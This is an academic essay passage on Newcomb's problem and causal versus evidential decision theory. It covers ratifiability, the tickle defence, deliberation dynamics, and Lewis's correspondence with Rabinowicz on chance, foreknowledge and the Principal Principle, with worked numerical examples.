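Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, turns the taunt on the people who use it. In his example, a player sees how a fair coin landed and then publicly plays Up or Down. A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears her move and tries to guess how it landed. Before the game, the demon reliably predicted her strategy, meaning what she would play on heads and what she would play on tails. If the coin lands heads, every theory tells her to play Up. If it lands tails, her expected payoffs are:

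| | The demon predicted Up on tails | The demon predicted Down on tails |
|---|---|---|
| She plays Up | 34 | 40 |
| She plays Down | 22 | 44 |

An evidential theorist expects the prediction to be right, so she compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and plays Down. Her moves then reveal how the coin landed, and she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of causal decision theory recommends Up, because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. Someone who plays Up however the coin lands reveals nothing about it, so the demon has to guess at random. When the demon wrongly guesses tails, she wins 400, which raises her average to 127.

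Weatherson does not conclude that evidential theory is false. The two theories disagree about what to play on tails, and the prize of 400 does not affect what either recommends there. Yet if that prize were below 60, the evidential theorist would do better on average. Weatherson thinks the taunt measures which theory it would have been best to adopt beforehand, not which act is rational now.

This example doesn't refute Lewis's proof, because the proof concerns a single choice with an announced reward, but Lewis conceded more than he had to. One-boxers who judge rationality by foreseeable wealth must also do so in Weatherson's game, where they fail that test. *Richness and rationality* (Bales 2018) also defends Lewis's view that the taunt doesn't settle the debate.

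### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Some evidential theorists, including Jeffrey, wanted to keep their theory and still take both boxes. No openly available account of Lewis's correspondence describes a letter to Jeffrey on this subject.

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey introduced ratifiability, which Skyrms calls an equilibrium concept. An act is *ratifiable* if you would still prefer it supposing you had finally decided on it. Jeffrey's idea, as Khan (2023) explains it in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, is that you should maximize news value as you expect to estimate it once you have decided, not as you estimate it now.

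Suppose you have decided to take one box, and that this makes you 99% confident that the million is there. If carrying out the decision tells you nothing more about the box, then

V(taking one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(taking both) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $991,000.

If you have decided to take one box, you would rather take both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If you have decided to take both, you are 1% confident that the million is there. Taking both is then worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

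This works only if the decision already provides all the evidence that the act would. People sometimes change their minds at the last moment, and a very good predictor might foresee that too. The act would then provide evidence that the decision did not, and one-boxing could again be the better news. Jeffrey later found ratifiability problematic, and eventually argued that Newcomb problems are not real decisions.

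### The tickle defence

A closely related defence appeals to self-knowledge. If you felt a tickle in your little finger whenever the predictor had put the million in the box, then once you had checked for the tickle, your choice would give you no further evidence about the money. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires is always as good as a tickle. Philosophers call this knowledge a *metatickle*.

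Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out Eells's reasoning. Something about you must allow the predictor to foresee your choice. If you are rational, it can influence your choice only by giving you certain beliefs and desires. So once you know what those are, your choice is no longer a sign of it. Writing M for the million's being in the box, A for an act and T for what you know about your beliefs and desires,

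P(M given A and T) = P(M given T).

The million is now equally probable whether you suppose that you take one box or both, so evidential theory recommends taking both for the additional thousand. The smoker in Stalnaker's letter would reason the same way if he were sure that smoking did not cause cancer. He would learn the bad news about his genes from his craving for a cigarette, and he would learn nothing more about them by smoking.

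Jeffrey argued similarly that people act on the credences they have when they finish deliberating. He applied this to the Prisoners' Dilemma, using Lewis's word "ratting". He argued that once you know what you have decided, you know nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as you will after acting.

Lewis accepted part of the defence. In *Causal decision theory*, in a passage Huttegger quotes, he agreed that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. Such people can face a Newcomb problem, and evidential theory then gives them what Lewis considered the wrong advice.

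His reply in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" suggests a further difficulty. A person may know exactly what she believes and wants and still be unsure which standard of rationality she will follow. Khan notes that Eells assumed the common cause does not work by changing the agent's decision rule. But one-boxers and two-boxers often agree about the facts, want the money equally, and differ only in their decision rule, so a sensible predictor would try to find out which rule the agent uses. Choosing one box would then still give someone torn between the two theories evidence that the million is there.

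The stakes make this difficulty worse. Call the amount by which one-boxing raises your credence in the million the gap. Then

V(one-boxing) − V(two-boxing) = $1,000,000 × gap − $1,000.

Evidential theory therefore favors one-boxing whenever the gap is greater than 0.001. This is equivalent to Lewis's 50.05% threshold, since the gap equals a + b − 1. Self-knowledge would have to remove almost all of the correlation to change the recommendation, because evidential theory still favors one-boxing when the gap is only 0.2 percentage points.

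### Can deliberation remove the correlation?

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent gets the self-knowledge they relied on. Skyrms tried to model the process in the 1980s and found that it could stall. In his model, an agent becomes more confident that she will do whichever act currently has the higher V. As she approaches certainty about what she will do, the difference in V between the acts shrinks to zero.

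In a simple version, let x be her credence that she will take both boxes, and let the gap be 3.92x(1 − x), which is 0.98 when she is evenly undecided. If she starts there, she finds one-boxing far better, so x falls. When x reaches about 0.00026, the gap is 0.001, the two acts are tied, and deliberation stops. She is almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain that she will take both boxes only if she was nearly certain of it at the start. Eells answered by adding an urgency to reach a decision. Huttegger objects that the recommendation then depends on how hurried the agent feels, which is not part of evidential theory.

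Huttegger changes a different assumption, letting the gap keep closing as the agent learns about her own inclinations, whether or not she is nearly certain what she will do. She may lean toward one box at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001 she starts to lean toward taking both, and she ends up certain that she will. He argues that a tie is no reason to stop deliberating, because she may have more to learn as long as her acts remain evidence about the box.

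He also replies to Lewis that causal decision theory is itself demanding, since an agent needs credences about everything that her acts might influence. He adds that the failings of imperfect agents are irrelevant if the aim is to compare the best version of each theory. This is a fair reply to the charge that evidential theory is too demanding for people. But it leaves Lewis's other question open, because a person who lacks the required self-knowledge still has to choose, and the two theories still differ on what she should do.

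Huttegger accepts that his reconciliation fails for an agent who believes the predictor knows more about how she chooses than she can discover by reflection. He regards her as an unusual case, someone who thinks hidden factors affect her choice and so does not see herself as acting purely on her reasons. But the predictor's record in Newcomb's story encourages that belief.

Khan accepts Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem and shows that it doesn't extend to *Death in Damascus*, a case from Gibbard and Harper. Death reliably predicts where Tereza will be tomorrow and will go there to meet her. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Khan values survival at 10 and makes fleeing cost 1:

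| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Neither act is ratifiable in the causal sense, because deciding on either gives Tereza reason to prefer the other. Joyce's version of causal decision theory recommends using a chance device that makes her flee with probability 0.474. Evidential theory recommends staying, since Death will probably find her either way and staying saves her the journey.

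Deliberation does not bring the theories together here. Let s be Tereza's credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f her credence that he is there given that she flees. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so the acts are tied when s + f = 0.9. Khan supposes that self-knowledge moves s and f toward each other by equal amounts, which seems the natural assumption, so their sum stays the same. If Death is 99% reliable, s starts at 0.01 and f at 0.99. Both move to 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. In Newcomb's problem the tie depends on the difference between the two credences, which deliberation shrinks, but here it depends on their sum. She would reach Joyce's answer only if s and f moved unequally, and at exactly the right speed.

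## How did Lewis's theory fare with chancy outcomes and knowledge of the future?

Lewis put chances into his dependency hypotheses so that his theory could handle gambles like the bet on the coin. Soon afterwards, Wlodek Rabinowicz found that Jordan Howard Sobel's rival theory could handle some decisions that Lewis's still could not. Rabinowicz compared the two theories in *Two Causal Decision Theories* (1982), and he and Lewis exchanged letters the same year. Huw Price later learned of the letters from Sobel and printed them as an appendix to *The Lion, the 'Which?' and the Wardrobe* (2009). It is unclear from public descriptions of the 2020 edition whether it includes Lewis's side of the exchange.

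### Sobel's version

Sobel's theory starts from single possible worlds. For each world w that might be the actual one, it considers what would tend to happen there if the agent performed an act A. Write T(w, A, w*) for the strength of the tendency, in w, for A to bring about the world w*. The expected utility of the act is then

U(A) = sum over worlds w of P(w) × [sum over worlds w* of T(w, A, w*) × V(w*)].

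The part in square brackets is the act's utility in one world. The agent averages this utility over all worlds, using her plain credences as weights.

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* fits all the standard versions of causal decision theory into this pattern. They differ in what they use for T. Lewis in effect uses the chance in w, at the time of choice, of w* given A. Sobel assumes less than Lewis. According to Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Sobel allows that there may be no fact even about what the chances would be.

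Lewis thought he could turn Sobel's theory into his own by grouping together the worlds that agree about what each act would tend to bring about. Each group would then be a dependency hypothesis. But Listwa (2018) reports in *The Faulty Signal Problem* that Rabinowicz showed a version of Sobel's theory applies to a wider set of problems than Lewis's. Lewis's theory is narrower because it requires every act to be compatible with every dependency hypothesis, and his formula gives no answer when an act and a hypothesis conflict.

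### Ordinary and centered chances

One way to break that requirement is to change the kind of chance the theory uses. *Ordinary* chances at the time of a choice depend only on what has happened up to then, while *centered* chances also depend on what happens afterwards. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz (2009) argues that decision theory should use centered chances.

Suppose an act has a 99% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 1% chance of an outcome worth −100. You perform it, and the bad outcome occurs. By ordinary chances, the utility of the act in that world is

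0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9.

By centered chances it is −100, because the bad outcome did follow, so its centered chance given the act was 1. If you don't act, there is no actual outcome to take into account, so suppose that the centered chances in that case are still 99% and 1%. The utility of acting is then:

| World | By ordinary chances | By centered chances |
|---|---|---|
| You act and the good outcome follows | 8.9 | 10 |
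| You act and the bad outcome follows | 8.9 | −100 |
| You don't act | 8.9 | 8.9 |

These are utilities in particular worlds, and you don't know which world you are in when you choose. If you think yourself equally likely to act or not, and otherwise follow the chances, your credences in the three worlds are 0.495, 0.005 and 0.5. The expected utility by centered chances is

0.495 × 10 + 0.005 × (−100) + 0.5 × 8.9 = 8.9,

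the same as by ordinary chances. Rabinowicz accepts that his theory differs little from its rivals in its practical advice, apart from some rather peculiar cases. He prefers it on philosophical grounds, though he admits that a precise definition of centered chance is hard to give.

The table also shows how Lewis's formula can fail where Sobel's succeeds. With centered chances, the hypothesis "if I acted, the good outcome would have a 99% chance" is true only in the world where you don't act. In the other two worlds, the chance is 1 or 0. The hypothesis is therefore incompatible with the act, so V(A and K) is undefined. Sobel's formula never combines the two, so it still gives 8.9.

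Lewis could avoid this failure by keeping to ordinary chances, which make the same hypothesis true in all three worlds. But Listwa argues that there are more problems that Lewis's formula cannot handle than Rabinowicz recognized, and that this limitation reflects a difference between two ways of thinking about deliberation. Within each dependency hypothesis, Lewis evaluates an act by conditional credence, so he still treats the act as evidence there, as Jeffrey did. Sobel uses imaging, which moves credence from each world to the worlds that the act would tend to bring about there. The difference does not affect the agent's choice as long as her credences match the chances, but it matters when she has reason to think she knows how a chancy process will turn out.

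### The Principal Principle and its exception

Lewis had already said what such an agent should believe. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), he argued that we need both credence and chance, and he connected them by a rule he called the *Principal Principle*. If X is the proposition that the chance of an outcome O is x, and E is any admissible evidence, then

P(O given X and E) = x.

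Someone who is certain that a coin is fair, for example, should give heads a credence of 0.5. Roughly, admissible evidence bears on the outcome only through its chance. The record of past tosses is admissible, but a reliable crystal ball's report of how the coin will land is not. Someone who trusts such a report should follow it even if she is sure that the coin is fair. Price (2011) notes in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that Lewis called it an "obvious blunder" to keep a credence of 0.5 in heads on learning that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses.

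A crystal ball would supply what Gallow calls *foreknowledge*, meaning knowledge about the future that the future events themselves cause. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter doesn't count, because that knowledge comes from past winters. Newcomb's predictor doesn't need foreknowledge, because he could predict your choice entirely from your character and history.

The act with the 1% chance of disaster shows why foreknowledge creates a problem for decision theory. Suppose you are almost certain that you will perform it, and a crystal ball has given you a credence of 0.9 that the disaster will follow. By ordinary chances, the act is worth 8.9 in every world, so its expected utility stays at 8.9. By centered chances, its expected utility is about 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89. Lewis's own formula, taken literally, also gives −89, because V(A and K) uses your credences, which now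 reflect the crystal ball. Replacing those credences with the known chances, which is safe in ordinary cases, would give 8.9 again.

Sobel had such cases in mind when he expressed reservations about the assumption that makes his theory equivalent to Lewis's. In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis answered that the reservations applied only to an agent who thinks he may have foreknowledge of chance processes. He had "no firm views" about such agents and found their situation "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

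Lewis had only declined to give an answer in the paper, but in his 1982 letter to Rabinowicz he went a little further and doubted that there was one. He wrote that it was "completely unclear what conduct would be rational" in such a case, and suggested that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might presuppose something that fails there.

When Lewis reprinted the paper in 1986, he added a postscript. He explains in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* that he attached postscripts where retractions or additions "seemed urgently needed", so he evidently thought the paper needed correcting or extending. His introduction doesn't mention Rabinowicz's criticism, so we can't tell from it whether he conceded the point about Sobel's wider range. In 1983 he had also written a five-page piece called "Richter's Problem", probably named after Reed Richter, who criticized causal decision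 theory in the 1980s. It was first published in 2023, in *Philosophical Manuscripts*.

### Price's argument that Lewis should take one box

Price thinks that Lewis could not consistently leave these cases open. His argument starts with a free bet on a coin that you know to be fair:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Going by the coin's chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails is worth $25. Then a trustworthy informant with a crystal ball tells you that the coin lands tails about 99% of the times you bet. If your credences follow this report, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails is worth $49.50.

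Lewis's exception to the Principal Principle requires your credences to follow the report. It doesn't mention acts, but Lewis held that having a set of credences is largely a matter of being disposed to act on them. It would be odd for him to give you a credence of 0.99 in tails and then have you bet as if it were 0.5. So it seems he should tell you to bet on tails.

Price next adds the option of not betting. You now learn from the report only that tails is 99% likely *given that you bet*. Lewis insisted on weighting dependency hypotheses by unconditional credences, so that an act's value would not depend on what the act merely indicates. Price takes the unconditional credence in tails to be 0.5, which makes heads the better bet. If Lewis recommends heads in both games, he ignores the crystal ball. If he recommends tails in both, he seems to abandon causal decision theory. If he changes his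 recommendation between the games, it depends on an option that nobody would take, since the bet is free.

This part of the argument is incomplete because your plain credence in tails also depends on how likely you think you are to bet. If that likelihood is x, your credence in tails is 0.99x + 0.5(1 − x), or 0.5 + 0.49x. Betting on tails is better when this exceeds two thirds, which happens when x is above about 0.34. Refusing free money would be silly, so your x should be far higher than that. Lewis can then recommend tails in both games without using conditional credences as his weights.

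Price's other example is harder to answer. You may take just a closed box, to be opened tomorrow, or the box and a visible $1,000. Someone will toss a fair coin at midnight, and the box will hold $1 million if the coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. The informant tells you that in 99% of cases the coin lands tails for people who take one box and heads for people who take both.

Lewis's dependency hypotheses concern chances, and the only one needed here is that the coin is fair whatever you do. Because you are certain of this hypothesis, the expected utility of each act is its V given that hypothesis. If your credences follow the informant, those values are the same as the ones evidential decision theory gives for Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

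Read literally, Lewis's formula therefore recommends one-boxing. With the chances inside V instead, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so the formula recommends two-boxing. But then the agent has to set aside evidence that Lewis thought should govern her credences.

The 1982 letter confirms that Lewis recognized a difficulty in cases of this kind. It doesn't support the suggestion in Price's 2009 subtitle that Lewis was a "closet one-boxer", because Lewis declined to call any choice in such cases rational. Price says he doesn't know whether Lewis noticed the conflict between his two commitments.

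Price objects that if a causal theory sets these cases aside, it escapes defeat "only by withdrawing from the field". If it can't be trusted with one extraordinary case, he asks, why trust it with Newcomb's problem, which is extraordinary too? Lewis could reasonably have answered that Newcomb's predictor can rely on ordinary past causes, while the crystal ball needs the future to influence the present. Someone can be unsure how to choose in a world with such influence and still be confident about how to choose in a world without it.

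### Changing the meaning of "cause"

Price's remedy uses an idea about chance from the philosopher Ned Hall. Hall treats chance as an expert on how evidence bears on outcomes, so the chances already reflect any evidence from a crystal ball. If a coin reliably matches an oracle's report, then it is not fair given that report, and no evidence is inadmissible. According to Bricker's (2024) review of *Philosophical Manuscripts*, Lewis too came to regard the Principal Principle as only an approximate constraint on credence, but for a different reason. He wanted the whole pattern of events in the world to fix the chances, and on that view the present chances give some probability to a future that would make those chances different.

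Price extends the idea to causation. He proposes that B depends causally on A if an expert deciding whether to do A would treat doing A as evidence about B. If your choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence for you about the million, then it counts as influencing the million, and causal decision theory recommends one-boxing. He thinks a smoker who treats giving up cigarettes as evidence that he lacks a cancer gene is mistaken about the evidence, for much the same reason that defenders of the tickle defence gave. So Price doesn't claim that the smoker can get rid of the gene by quitting.

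A two-boxer will suspect that Price has won by redefining a word. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, try to turn this complaint against the two-boxer with an example from the British philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that envelopes never contain a bill if he says "Click!" before opening them, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for the man to keep saying it. If each "Click!" costs him tuppence, he faces a Newcomb problem.

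Price and Liu ask what makes it true that saying "Click!" doesn't cause the absence of a bill. If the causal theorist answers that paying to say it would be irrational, she has assumed the verdict she wanted to prove. If she answers that causes never come after their effects, she has to explain why a rule about the order of events should determine what is worth paying for.

Lewis had made a similar demand of theories of chance. He refused to accept chance as a mysterious extra feature of the world because he hadn't "the faintest notion" how it could be rational to match one's credences to such a thing. Price and Liu, who describe his commitment to two-boxing as unwavering, think he missed the parallel with causation. But it is more obvious why causation should guide action than why a mysterious quantity should guide belief. People deliberate in order to affect what happens, so it makes sense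 for them to care about what their acts would affect. The "Click!" case is persuasive largely because a perfect record with no other explanation tempts us to believe that the word does affect the mail.

### Gallow's reply

Gallow denies that foreknowledge creates any new threat to causal decision theory. He thinks some of the alleged problems are not problems, others concern how to suppose that one had acted differently, and the rest are old difficulties in an unfamiliar form.

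Gallow begins with a case that involves no foreknowledge. You must take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty, which always have the same contents. If a predictor predicted that you would take Lefty, each box holds $100. If he predicted Righty, each holds $10. You are certain that his prediction was correct. Evidential theory values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so an evidential theorist would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A friend who could see into the boxes would think this a waste, because both hold the same amount. Gallow's diagnosis is that the evidential theorist mistakes control over what it is reasonable to believe about the money for control over the money itself.

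His next case replaces the predictor with an oracle. On Christmas Eve, there are two presents from Santa, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker that makes no difference to who opens which present. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the present you will put the sticker on contains the toy. Should you put the sticker on your own present?

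Evidential theory recommends that you do, since it would be excellent news. Gallow thinks it makes no difference, because Santa has already packed the presents. Suppose you put the sticker on your own present and it contains the toy. According to Gallow, if you had put the sticker on your sister's present, that present would still have held coal, and the oracle's report would have been different, because the outcome causes the report. He reaches this conclusion by imagining your choice made independently of its own causes and then following its effects forward. He therefore rejects the alternative reasoning, on which the oracle would still have made the same true prophecy and the toy would have been in your sister's present.

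Another way to protect the theory is to deny that foreknowledge is possible. In *No Crystal Balls*, Spencer (2018) argues that the present can't contain information about parts of the future that are still undetermined. But as Gallow points out, a person could have good reason to think she had met an oracle even if oracles are impossible, and she would still have to decide what to do.

Gallow defends causal decision theory in general, and he allows that Lewis's version may have troubles of its own. Price's midnight coin is a likely example. A friend who knew that the coin would land tails would want you to take both boxes, but only if it would land tails whichever choice you made. There is already such a fact about Santa's presents, but Lewis could not assume there is one about a coin still to be tossed, because he denied that there is always a fact about how a chancy process would have turned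 out. He could point out that the chance of tails is 50% whichever choice you make, but choosing on that basis means disregarding the crystal ball.
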